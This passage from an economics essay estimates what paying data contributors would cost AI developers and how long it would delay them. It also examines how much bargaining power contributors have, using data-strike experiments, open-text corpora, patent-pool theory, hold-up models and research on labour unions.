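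At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, the 7.5 trillion words behind Claude Opus 5 would cost about $16 billion. That is about eleven times the cost of a $1.5 billion training run, which fits the lower end of their range. But it is only about 40% of Anthropic's annual compute spending and a fifth of its annual revenue. The comparisons differ so much because Kandpal and Raffel compare a whole corpus with a single final run, while a developer's R&D compute costs four to ten times as much as its final runs. Developers also reuse most of a corpus from one model to the next, so a single payment could cover several models.

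Even so, no developer would pay the $16 billion replacement cost for text it can already read. Replacement cost is what it would take to produce the text again, whereas a market price depends on what the seller gives up and what the buyer gains. People who wrote old forum posts did so for reasons unrelated to AI, and most lose nothing by selling a copy. A developer gains almost nothing from any one post, so the price of most web text would be close to zero.

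An organisation that really could withhold all the data might charge a great deal for it, but a developer paying for every word would use fewer words, which would reduce the bill. Kandpal and Raffel mention research in which models trained on the same text up to four times with little loss of quality, and other work on filtering a corpus down to its best parts.

Replacement cost does cap the price in one way, because a developer wouldn't pay more for existing text than it would cost to commission equally useful text. But Kandpal and Raffel's figure is far below that cap, because it assumes people write at typing speed for $3.85 an hour, and nobody can write a physics textbook that way. At *Britannica*'s cost per word, the same corpus would cost $6 trillion. A cap that high would limit prices only in narrow fields where a developer needs just a few thousand documents and can hire people to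 write them.

### From cost to delay

A simple formula turns an extra cost into a delay. Suppose that a developer's budget is B today and multiplies by g every year, so that it reaches B·gᵗ after t years. The developer can afford a project that costs C when B·gᵗ = C. If paid data adds a fraction x to the cost, the developer must wait until B·gᵗ = (1 + x)C. The extra wait is:

delay in years = ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

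With Cottier's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, a 10% cost increase causes a delay of ln(1.1)/ln(2.4) = 0.095/0.875 = 0.109 years, or about 1.3 months, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is how long a budget growing at that rate takes to increase by 10%.

The faster budgets grow, the less an extra cost matters. In the table, the growth rate of 3.5x per year is Epoch AI's latest figure for training costs. The 4x rate is for Anthropic's compute spending and comes from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, which puts OpenAI's rate at 3x. The slowest rate, 1.9x, follows from the base scenario in *Memory Scarcity*, where the cost of a frontier run rises from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030.

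| Yearly growth of the budget | Cost rises by 10% | Cost rises by 50% | Cost rises elevenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 1.8 months | 7.8 months | 3.9 years |
| 2.4 times | 1.3 months | 5.6 months | 2.7 years |
| 3.5 times | 0.9 months | 3.9 months | 1.9 years |
| 4 times | 0.8 months | 3.5 months | 1.7 years |

These delays apply to a project of a given dollar cost. The delay in reaching a given amount of computation would be shorter, because chips also improve. Epoch AI finds that the computation in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year, so if paid data stayed at 10% of the cost, a developer would reach a given amount about three weeks late.

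The next table shows the formula's results for the possible data bills of a developer that spends $40 billion a year on compute, as Anthropic now does, and whose budget grows 3.5-fold a year. The results assume that the developer pays the whole bill out of its compute budget.

| Bill for data | Amount | Share of compute spending | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty licences the size of Reddit's | $1.2 billion a year | 3% | 9 days |
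| The authors' settlement | $1.5 billion, once | 4% | 11 days |
| Levy of 3% on all revenue | $2.4 billion a year | 6% | 17 days |
| Levy of 10% on all revenue | $8.1 billion a year | 20% | 8 weeks |
| Kandpal and Raffel's minimum wages | $16 billion, once | 40% | 3 months |
| The settlement's price for a whole corpus | $320 billion, once | 800% | 21 months |

If the developer took the money only from research and not from the compute that serves its customers, the delays would be up to 50% longer. For a developer with no research to cut back besides a single $1.5 billion training run, the minimum-wage bill would cause a delay of about two years.

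At any price contributors have obtained so far, the cost alone would delay a developer of this size by days or weeks. A delay of years would require paying for every word in the corpus at a higher price than anyone has paid. These estimates come from a model, and some of its assumptions overstate the delay while others understate it.

The argument that paying for data would slow a developer assumes that money limits the developer. Anthropic's purchases of short-notice compute in 2026 suggest that it was short of chips rather than cash, because it knowingly paid much more than its long contracts charge for similar machines. *Trends in AI* puts the time to build the largest data centres at about two years, and spending less on data would not shorten that. In an August analysis in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Campbell Hutcheson also judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle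 to growth in frontier compute. If chips or electricity are the limit, a developer could pay for data without delaying training.

This could reverse if investment dried up. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, and EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. It would have to keep paying for those machines even if revenue fell short, so a large data bill would then compete with salaries and experiments. The formula also assumes steady growth. As the first table's top row shows, a 10% cost increase would delay development twice as long at a growth rate of 1.9 as at 3.5.

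The formula also assumes that the developer uses the same data as before and pays for it. Switching to cheaper text would lower the bill but might produce a worse model, and that loss would have to count as an additional delay. The formula leaves out time spent waiting for permission, which could delay a developer however small the fee.

Whether a payment recurs also makes a large difference. A one-off payment for old works sets a developer back in the year it pays, but the developer catches up because the next year's budget doesn't include the charge. The delays in the table for single payments are therefore temporary. A charge that stays at the same share of costs keeps the developer behind by the same amount for as long as it lasts. A levy equal to 6% of compute spending would delay every later model by 17 days, and the delays would not accumulate from year to year.

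Recurring fees of a fixed size fall between these cases. Twenty Reddit-sized licences would cost a total of $1.2 billion a year, which is 3% of a $40 billion budget but would be about a quarter of one percent if the budget grew 3.5 times a year for two more years. To keep their share from shrinking, contributors would need to negotiate a percentage, or a fee that rises with the size of the model. Payments for new work, such as a daily news feed or a doctor's time, are most likely to keep growing, because developers have to keep buying it.

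A charge on revenue, like the royalty in India's plan, is due after training, so it mainly reduces the money available for the next run. Developers could pass some of the charge on to customers by raising prices, and the research budget would then lose less than the tables show.

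## Whether developers could do without the contributors

The cost estimates assume that a developer keeps using the same data and pays for it. The developer could instead refuse to pay and train without the data of the contributors who are asking for payment. Their bargaining power depends on how much worse the model would be after the developer replaced as much of their work as it could.

### The value of one contributor and the value of a group

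A contributor's marginal value is the worth of a model trained on everybody's data, minus the worth of the same model trained without theirs:

marginal value of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Suppose three doctors have each described how to treat the same rare disease. Any one description is enough to teach a model the treatment, and a model that knows it is worth $90,000 more to its developer. Each doctor's marginal value, the amount the developer would lose if only that doctor withdrew, is zero because the other two descriptions remain. If all three withdraw together, the developer loses $90,000.

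The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, shares out the $90,000. It imagines the doctors joining one at a time, credits each with what they add on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

Shapley value of i = average of [v(earlier arrivals and i) − v(earlier arrivals)]

Three doctors can arrive in six orders. Each doctor comes first in two of them, adding $90,000, and adds nothing in the other four, so each adds $30,000 on average.

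The Shapley value is a rule for dividing money and doesn't predict what a group can demand. Suppose three doctors and a free textbook all describe the same treatment. With the textbook counted as a fourth contributor, each doctor still has a Shapley value of $22,500, but the developer would lose nothing if all three doctors withdrew. A group's power comes from how much the developer would lose without the whole group, given everything that remains available, so the group has to include nearly everyone who could supply the same thing. Dai and colleagues point out that anyone who sells their own work also sells part of what others know. If one doctor sold for $1,000, the other two would have nothing left to sell.

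Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* that calculating exact Shapley values requires a separate model for every combination of contributors. With twenty contributors, that would be more than a million models. Researchers therefore usually remove one large group and measure how much performance drops.

### What models lose when a group withdraws

In 2019, Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated "data strikes" by removing groups of users from a set of film ratings and measuring how much worse a recommendation system became. Strikes could do real damage, which grew with the number of strikers. Language models may be less vulnerable, because they can learn most facts from many people, whereas a recommender needs your own ratings to learn your taste in films.

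Fan and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for language models. They trained small models of 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. One model's corpus included pages regardless of robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may copy from a website. Another left out every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. A third also left out 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the ten tests.

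| Training text | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 32.0 | 42.0 | 52.2 | 42.5 |
| Without sites that opted out | 32.0 | 42.0 | 57.5 | 42.8 |
| Also without news publishers | 31.8 | 42.0 | 55.2 | 42.6 |

The publishers' withdrawal made almost no difference to test scores. The model trained without the opted-out sites comes out slightly ahead, but only because of Winogrande, where guessing scores 50. On the other nine tests it is 0.3 points behind.

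Fan and colleagues think republished articles explain much of this. Before the filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with the New York Times site. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, because other sites had copied the articles. A newspaper that withdraws from training can't remove those copies.

Some groups were harder to replace. Models trained without the opted-out sites were worse at facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting deliberately altered facts. When Fan and colleagues continued training a model with the blocked medical sites added back, it improved noticeably. Medical publishers therefore seem to have more leverage than newspapers, at least over pretraining.

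These models may have been too weak to show what a frontier model would lose, because they scored only 32% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tested commercial models instead and found that the effect of access to books depended on the model's size.

Jia and Nagaraj studied Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books assembled for training language models. They took 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, and chose up to 100 passages from each. They hid one name in each passage and asked the model to supply it. Comparing the two halves directly could mislead, since Books3 might contain better-known books, so they used the year of publication to predict whether a book was in the collection. Books3 has many books from the early 2010s and few from after 2018. Jia and Nagaraj argue that the year has little other effect on what a model knows,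 after accounting for a book's popularity.

A book's inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, a 23% gain relative to the average of 12%. The gain was 21% for GPT-4o, 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and a larger Llama model, and undetectable for the smallest Llama. It was larger for obscure books than for popular ones, which models can also learn about from reviews and summaries. The effect was negative for the most popular books, a result Jia and Nagaraj find puzzling. They conclude that owners of unusual content should have more bargaining power.

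Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that the test measures memorisation and reveals "almost nothing" about how well a model translates, drafts or summarises. He is right that recalling a character's name is a narrow skill, and Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge the limitation. Their result shows that models learn something from particular books, but not that a developer would pay much for what they learn.

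*Stacked from One* (2026) offers some evidence that training on books has a wider benefit. Models that continued their training without Books3 were worse at predicting the next word in scientific papers, old novels and mathematical texts. The paper suggests this is because professional writers produce well-structured prose with few errors. If so, books, like the doctors' descriptions, would be valuable as a class even though the developer could spare any one of them.

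### Models that use only open text

Open text is the main substitute for works whose owners refuse permission. It includes public-domain works, whose copyright has expired or never existed, and openly licensed works, which anyone may use, change and share for any purpose. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues assembled eight terabytes of open text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, Wikipedia, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

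Kandpal and colleagues first trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from different collections. The Common Pile model beat those trained on earlier open collections in every test. It also beat a model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web crawl, on exam and science questions, but the FineWeb model did better on most of the other tests. The Common Pile model was clearly worse at everyday common sense. They note that the Common Pile has few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports. The people hardest to replace in this experiment were therefore amateurs, who belong to no collecting society.

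Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion weights. The version trained on a trillion tokens beat models of the same size and budget, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests. The version trained on two trillion was competitive with Llama 2. These are respectable results, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model, did better than Comma on most tests, though they warn that the comparison is unfair because Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the two-trillion version of Comma.

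At roughly four bytes per token, eight terabytes of open text is only about two trillion tokens before filtering, or at most a fifth of Claude Opus 5's corpus. Training the larger Comma model required repeating some sources up to 16 times. Open text can replace licensed text at the scale of a 2023 model, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a current one.

The largest attempt to respect refusals while training on the web is Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025, *Apertus*) applied January 2025 opt-outs to pages crawled since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. They checked only the two million largest web domains and treated sites without a readable robots.txt file as available. Apertus therefore tests the effect of letting owners opt out, not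 of requiring everyone's consent first.

Apertus did well against other fully open models, but it isn't close to the frontier. According to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), the 70-billion-parameter model remains well behind models of similar size whose developers keep their data secret, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer who works with Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

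Some users blame the missing data for part of this gap, but the same engineer said that catching up would take more computing capacity and investment. The research team doesn't have a frontier developer's budget, and one of its leaders said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim was not to compete with private companies' frontier models. Two years is therefore an upper limit on the delay from respecting opt-outs, and most of the gap probably has other causes.

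Public-domain text alone is a much poorer substitute. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on English text from before 1931, a total of 260 billion tokens (Willison, 2026). On *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie scored 20–23% for historical knowledge and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98%. Most of that gap probably comes from Gemini's far greater resources, since Qwen2.5 7B, a small modern model, scored only 26%. But Talkie's training text contains nothing from the past 95 years, and more computing power would not fix that.

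Open text is also scarce outside English. *The German Commons* (2025) collects 154 billion openly licensed German tokens, about 1% of what Apertus trained on. So German publishers may be harder to replace than English ones, and publishers in smaller languages harder still, though developers earn less from those languages.

Open text mainly weakens the bargaining position of publishers of general reference works and textbooks. It doesn't create a new group that can bargain, because Wikipedia's editors and the programmers who share code have already given everyone permission to use their work, often without AI in mind. They can't withdraw that permission for what they have published, so they can only stop contributing.

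### Existing works and new ones

Developers have already copied most of the existing stock of public works, so contributors can withhold little of it. A site's opt-out from Common Crawl applies only to later crawls, and older copies stay in circulation. Developers may have copied paywalled works too. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested OpenAI's models on passages from 34 O'Reilly technical books. GPT-4o recognised the paywalled passages with a score of 82%, where 50% is chance. The sample is small and the evidence indirect, but it suggests that OpenAI had trained on the paywalled text.

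New works, which Peukert's model also treats separately, differ from existing ones because nobody can copy an article before a journalist writes it. A strike by contributors would mostly affect the supply of new works, so its effect would start small and grow as the existing data became outdated.

Among data contributors, website owners have withdrawn their data most visibly. Fan and colleagues traced the robots.txt files of the most important sites that now block AI crawlers, and found that some blocked the crawler of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as early as 2021. Blocks on OpenAI's crawler spread from mid-2023. By April 2024, restrictions covered 5–7% of the tokens in three large web collections. But robots.txt is only a request, and a developer can ignore it and copy the page anyway.

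Photographers have also held back work, as the 21% fall in uploads to Unsplash shows. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, according to a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. That decline is a less clear sign of a reaction to AI training, because most of those programmers had switched to ChatGPT rather than stopped in protest.

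Search engines and AI assistants draw visitors away from the sites that make them useful. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) call this the "paradox of reuse" in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*. Fewer visitors mean fewer contributors, which could eventually hurt developers. But this decline gives contributors no leverage, because nobody can offer to end it in return for payment.

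Protests have gone badly for contributors when a platform controlled their work. In May 2024 some Stack Overflow users deleted or defaced their answers after the site agreed to supply OpenAI. The company restored the posts and suspended accounts. In June 2023 Reddit moderators closed thousands of forums over new charges for software that reads the site. Reddit threatened to replace moderators who kept their forums closed. Most forums reopened, and the charges stayed. The main grievance was the loss of independent apps, not AI training, but the dispute showed that Reddit controlled the archive, which it licensed to Google eight months later.

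### Substitutes for new human work

Developers can replace some of the data contributors supply with synthetic data. For example, a model can turn one chapter of a chemistry textbook into hundreds of exercises. This most weakens the bargaining position of people who write routine explanations and exercise books. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that firms can replace data with computing power to some extent, but that synthetic data can't fully replace varied real data for unusual cases and new subjects. They add that nobody has measured how easily one replaces the other. A model also can't generate tomorrow's news, and models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse. Producing synthetic data adds few new contributors, since a small staff can choose the source texts and check the results.

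A developer can also train on the answers of someone else's model. This weakens the bargaining position of everyone who contributed to that model, because the developer gets some benefit from their work without dealing with them. It also weakens the position of annotators, since the model writes example answers they would otherwise write. The model's owner becomes a new party that can withhold training data, and its terms may forbid this use.

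Those terms are hard to enforce after data has changed hands. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) used leading commercial models to write the questions in a Tamil language model's training conversations, but used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to write the answers. An audit still found that an earlier stage of training had used two public Tamil datasets that other people had made with frontier models. One of them has a licence that allows commercial use, although the licence of the English original does not. Copying other models helps developers behind the frontier more than those at it, who have few better models to copy.

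Reinforcement learning reduces the need for worked examples. The model attempts a task in an environment such as a copy of a software project, and a program checks whether the result works. Training then makes successful approaches more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the method raised a model's score on a hard American mathematics competition from 16% to 71%, without any human-written solutions at that stage. The model had already learned from ordinary text in pretraining, so the method replaced only some human work.

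This mostly weakens the bargaining position of programmers who post solutions and publishers of answer books. It also creates jobs for people who build the environments, set the tasks and write the checks. These workers could organise, but a developer can reuse a finished environment for many models, so they have the most bargaining power before they deliver it.

Users' conversations are another substitute. People bring an assistant real problems and correct its mistakes, which reduces the need for forum posts and paid raters. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe free or subsidised services as an implicit payment for this data. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, can volunteer feedback to improve Apertus.

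Where an assistant has an opt-out setting, its users can strike more easily than Reddit's moderators could, because they can keep their data out of training and still use the product. But each user is replaceable, and a strike would need millions of people who don't know each other to take part. Organisations are better placed to bargain. Most of the world's data sits in private systems, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who estimate that foundation models have used less than 0.01% of it. Much of the rest is surely useless for training, but a hospital group or an association of law firms might hold records that a developer can't find elsewhere.

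Commissioned expert work weakens the bargaining position of owners of textbooks and specialist reference works, because an expert can explain the same facts in new words. The experts who do this work have the best chance of any contributors of bargaining successfully. Developers can't scrape their work in advance, so a strike would interrupt the supply immediately, and open text and automatic checks are poor substitutes for their judgement.

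How much a strike would hurt a developer depends on how many other people could do the work. Someone who rates the politeness of answers competes with workers in many countries, and increasingly with models. Far fewer people specialize in a rare cancer, and a modest number of them could form a group like the three doctors. They would still have to find each other, which is hard when recruiters such as Mercor don't reveal whose model the work is for. They would also have to persuade colleagues not to take the vacant jobs.

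The developer would keep everything the experts had already delivered, so a strike could delay its next model but not damage the current one. If the strike covered only one developer, that developer would fall behind its rivals and have a strong reason to settle. If it covered every developer equally, none would fall behind the others, and they might all decide to wait.

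## Whether joint bargaining makes data dearer or cheaper

Experts have more leverage when they strike together than when they strike one at a time, but in some markets joint bargaining lowers the price of data. The effect depends on whether the goods on sale are complements, which are worth more together, or substitutes, which can replace each other.

### Copper, zinc and patents

In 1838 Antoine Cournot considered a brass manufacturer who had to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. In his model, brass cost more and the two monopolists earned less in total than if one company had sold both metals. Shapiro (2001), in *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, applied the same reasoning to patents.

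Suppose that n owners each control something that every buyer needs and that costs nothing to supply. Owner i charges pᵢ, P is the sum of all the charges, and buyers take Q = 100 − P units. Owner i earns pᵢ(100 − P). Raising the charge by a small amount brings in that much more on each of the 100 − P units sold, but loses pᵢ on every sale that disappears. The gain and the loss balance when:

pᵢ = 100 − P

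Every owner faces the same condition, so adding up the n charges gives P = n(100 − P), and therefore:

P = 100n/(n + 1)

| Who sets the price | Total price | Units sold | Owners' combined income | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint seller | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Two separate owners | 67 | 33 | 2,222 | 556 |
| Nine separate owners | 90 | 10 | 900 | 50 |

An owner who raises their price considers their own lost sales, but not the sales the other owners lose as a result. A joint seller considers all of these losses and therefore charges less. With nine owners, joint selling raises each owner's income from 100 to 278 and makes buyers' gains 25 times as large.

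Patent lawyers call the build-up of separate charges royalty stacking. Lemley and Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, noted that engineers had identified thousands of patents as essential to the standards for third-generation mobile phones. Apple, Intel, Microsoft and three other technology companies funded the research, and such companies often have to pay these royalties.

Owners can avoid stacking by forming a patent pool, which licenses all their patents as a package and divides the income. American aircraft makers formed one in 1917, after Franklin D. Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, pressed them to. A collecting society's blanket licence does much the same for songs.

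### When joint selling raises the price

Now suppose that two publishers own equally good chemistry textbooks, and a developer needs only one. If they sell separately, each can win the sale by undercutting the other, so the price falls towards zero. If one agent sells both books, the agent can charge the monopoly price of 50. Joint selling then makes buyers pay more and reduces use, as any cartel does.

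Most goods are only partly interchangeable. If demand for each of two books is 100 − 2p₁ + p₂, where p₁ is the book's own price and p₂ is its rival's, separate publishers each charge about 33, while a joint agent charges 50 per book.

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole proposed that a regulator could tell a useful pool from a cartel, without measuring demand, by letting members license their own patents outside the pool. In the textbook example, the agent's price of 50 brings in 2,500, or 1,250 for each publisher. A publisher who undercut the agent by charging 49 would earn almost 2,500 alone, so the cartel price would collapse. The copper owner would not gain by undercutting the package. If the zinc owner asks 25 separately, the copper owner must charge less than 25 to beat the package price, and would earn less than the 1,250 it already gets from the package.

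A pool that forbids independent licensing therefore deserves suspicion. Lerner, Tirole and Strojwas (2003) found in *Cooperative Marketing Agreements Between Competitors* that real pools fit the theory, since those containing substitute patents were unlikely to allow independent licensing. Gilbert's *Collective Rights Organizations* lists it among the safeguards for bodies that license many owners' rights.

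By this test, the British opt-in licence looks harmless because large publishers can still sell to developers directly, but sectoral data bargaining looks like a cartel because it would rule out separate deals. Supporters of sectoral bargaining reasonably reply that the test treats separate sellers' prices as the fair standard. If a dominant buyer holds those prices down, as in the model by Dai and colleagues, a higher joint price can increase the supply of data. This defence is strongest for paid experts, who face few buyers and have to do new work. It is weak for old web text, since a higher price can't produce more of it.

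### Which case training data resembles

Economic models of training data differ on whether works are complements or substitutes. In Peukert's formula, half of all works would be worth only 14% as much as all of them, which makes the halves strong complements. Dai and colleagues treat creators' works as partial substitutes, because people who follow the same trends make the same mistakes.

The experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that bodies of training text are closer to substitutes than complements. Removing about 12% of the text hardly changed average test scores, whereas Peukert's formula would put the loss of value at about 31%. The experiments don't refute Peukert, because small models' test scores are a rough guide to what users would pay for a large model, but they make strong complementarity between bodies of ordinary web text hard to believe.

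Works on the same subject are usually substitutes, and a society that represents all the chemistry textbooks would probably raise their price. Works on different subjects are closer to complements, because a general assistant that knows chemistry but no law or programming is worth much less than one that knows all three. A single licence covering every subject could therefore cost less than separate licences from each field's society. But Cournot's result applies fully only when the buyer needs every input, and a developer can release a model that is weak in one field.

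The effect of joint bargaining on price also depends on timing. Before training, a developer can replace an expensive novel with another, but after training it can't easily remove the novel from the model. If a court could order the developer to withdraw the model, the developer would need permission from every owner whose work it had used. Works that were substitutes before training would become complements, and the owners' separate claims would add up. A joint licence that also covered finished models would be worth most to developers in this case, and could easily cost less than settling the claims one by one.

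### Bargaining when each side can walk away

Cournot's owners post a price and buyers respond. In negotiations over large archives, the two sides usually haggle, and economists describe this with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Each party receives what it would get without a deal, plus a share of the gain that the deal creates:

price = seller's cost + B × (value to buyer − seller's cost − buyer's gain without the deal)

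B is the seller's bargaining skill, from 0 to 1, and a value of ½ splits the gain equally. In an example from Lemley and Shapiro, a buyer values a product at $100 and it costs the seller $40 to make. The deal creates a gain of $60, and an equal split sets the price at $70. If the buyer could instead pay $40 for an older product worth $80 to them, they would gain $40 without the deal. The new product would then add only $20, and the price would fall to $50.

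The three doctors in the earlier example would get a total of $45,000 through a joint representative, half of what their descriptions are worth to the developer, but nothing if they negotiated separately.

Separate negotiations can also cost a developer more than joint ones when every owner is essential. Suppose that a project is worth 100, needs the consent of two owners, and pays neither unless both agree. Each owner splits with the developer whatever remains after the other's fee, so each fee is ½(100 − the other fee), or 33. The total is 67, and with nine owners it would be 90, as in Cournot's case. A joint representative who split the 100 evenly with the developer would get 50. Unlike Cournot's charges, these fixed fees don't reduce use of the finished product, but they leave the developer with only 33 (with two owners) or 10 (with nine) to cover the cost of building it.

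Bargaining doesn't always lead to stacking. Spulber's *Patent Licensing and Bargaining with Innovative Complements and Substitutes* models inventors who first offer licences and then bargain with each producer. Total royalties in the model are lower than a monopolist selling the whole bundle would charge, and the outcome maximises the joint profits of inventors and producers. How owners sell may therefore matter as much as how many there are. Standard terms attached to web pages, like those of the RSL Collective, are closer to Cournot's posted prices, while a publisher's private deal with a developer is closer to Spulber's bargaining.

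### Hold-up

The timing of negotiations affects investment as well as price. Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, compared a union that signs a binding contract with one that can bargain after the firm has bought its machines. Without a binding contract, a union with any power reduces investment because the firm expects to share the return on money that it alone has spent, a problem economists call hold-up.

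Suppose a training run costs $1.5 billion and the model will earn $2.4 billion after running costs. If contributors and the developer negotiate before the run, they split the $0.9 billion gain equally, $0.45 billion each. If they negotiate afterwards, the $1.5 billion is already spent, so they split the whole $2.4 billion. The developer receives $1.2 billion, which is $0.3 billion less than it spent. A developer that foresees this won't train the model, and contributors will get nothing.

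Contributors would do better with less bargaining power. With a quarter of it, they would take $0.6 billion after the run, the developer would still make $0.3 billion, and the project would go ahead. Once their share passes 37.5%, the developer can't recover its costs. Similarly, Grout proved that the lack of a binding contract benefits a union whose power is below a critical level and hurts one whose power is above it.

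The danger also depends on what the firm could recover if talks failed. Grout showed that the firm behaves as if its capital cost more than the purchase price, and that this extra cost grows as the resale value falls. With equal bargaining power, the training run has to earn at least:

$1.5 billion + ($1.5 billion − what the developer could recover)

If nothing is recoverable, the threshold is $3 billion. If the developer could recover $0.9 billion, the threshold would fall to $2.1 billion and the run would go ahead. A developer can use a data centre for another model, so much of its spending is safe from hold-up, but it can't recover the computing time used for a finished run.

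After a model is trained, contributors can force its developer to give them better terms only if they can still withhold or take away something it needs. Annotators who have delivered their work can't, and news publishers can withhold only new articles. Copyright owners would have the most power if courts were willing to order developers to withdraw models.

A patent example from Lemley and Shapiro shows how large the effect could be. A patented feature adds $1 to the value of each unit of a product that earns a $10 margin. If the two sides negotiate before the company designs the product, an equal split gives the patent owner 50 cents per unit. If a court bans the finished product and no redesign is possible, they bargain over the whole $10, and the owner gets $5. One novel in a trained model is an extreme case, since it adds almost nothing to the model's value but its owner might be able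 to block the whole model.

Lemley and Shapiro recommend delaying such bans so that companies have time to redesign. For AI, a court could let a developer keep selling the current model but require it to leave the work out of the next one. Since 2006, American courts have weighed the circumstances of each patent case instead of ordering bans almost automatically.

Binding agreements made in advance remove most of the problem. Gabriele Cardullo and Giovanni Sulis explain in their IZA World of Labor survey, *Unions and investment in intangible capital*, that if a union that isn't averse to risk bargains over wages, jobs and investment together in a long-term contract, its power affects its share of the gains but not the amount invested. Repeated dealings also help, because each side can punish the other for opportunism.

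A data licence would need to fix the rate before a training run starts and last at least as long as the resulting model is on sale. HarperCollins's three-year term is probably long enough for most models today. These terms protect the developer, but contributors can't ask for more if the model does unexpectedly well, unless the contract already gives them a percentage.

India's proposed royalties on models that companies have already trained are a form of hold-up by the state. They can't discourage finished training runs, but they could lead developers to expect the same treatment for future models.

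### What happened when workers unionised

The best evidence on hold-up comes from labour unions. It applies only by analogy, because most data contributors don't work for the developer, but research spending is a sunk cost in both settings.

*Do unions affect innovation?*, by Bradley, Kim and Tian, compared American companies where workers narrowly voted for a union with those where they narrowly voted against one. Close votes are decided almost by chance, so this comparison helps separate the effect of unionizing from other differences between companies. Three years after a narrow union win, companies produced 8.7% fewer patents, and other patents cited their work 12.5% less. Research spending fell, some of the most inventive employees left, and companies moved innovation to other states. The effect wasn't statistically significant in states with right-to-work laws, which weaken unions.

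This is fairly strong evidence that unions reduced innovation, but weaker evidence that hold-up was the reason. Bradley and colleagues also mention a 2004 study by John DiNardo and David Lee, which used a similar design and found very little effect on wages, sales or productivity. If unions weren't raising wages, they weren't taking much of the return on investment, at least in pay.

*R&D and Unionism* (Menezes-Filho, Ulph and van Reenen, 1998) found a different pattern in Britain. Unionised plants and companies did less research, but the difference vanished once the paper accounted for factors such as the technology available in each industry, because unions were more common in older companies and low-technology industries. Companies with a few union members did more research than those with none. *Do unions affect innovation in Italy?*, a 2018 study for the Italian institute INAPP, found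 that unionised firms were more likely to file patents, though this correlation doesn't show that unions were the cause.

Research from Italy and Germany also suggests that bargaining needn't lead to hold-up. *Rent-sharing, Holdup, and Wages* (Card, Devicienti and Maida, 2010) found that wages in the Veneto region differed by around 10% between profitable and unprofitable firms. Workers therefore shared in profits, but apparently only after the firm had covered the full cost of its capital. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) used a 1994 German reform to compare companies with and without workers on the board. Those with worker directors had 40–50% more capital in the long run, and their wages were no higher. But a board seat gives workers a different kind of power from a strike, and it lets them see the company's plans.

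Pooled evidence is more negative. *Unions and Innovation* (Doucouliagos and Laroche, 2013) combines the results of earlier studies and concludes that unions reduced investment in innovation in every country considered. The effect had shrunk over time and was larger where labour markets were more flexible. IZA World of Labor reports a study of manufacturing in 11 rich countries between 1980 and 2000, in which stronger unions were associated with lower investment, especially in industries where that investment was hard to recover. The effect was much smaller where the law banned strikes during an agreement or required arbitration, as hold-up theory predicts.

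AI developers spend heavily on research that they can't resell, so they are among the firms most exposed to hold-up. But even the American estimate implies only a modest delay. If a frontier developer cut its training budget by 8.7%, and budgets otherwise grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach a given spending level about four weeks late. Patents and training budgets differ greatly, so this gives only a rough sense of scale. The findings also suggest that the rules of bargaining matter more than whether people bargain, which favours fixed terms and arbitration over repeated strikes.

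### Lump sums, unit charges and revenue shares

The form of payment to contributors affects AI development separately from the amount. Contributors could receive a lump sum, a fee for each unit of data or use, or a share of the developer's revenue.

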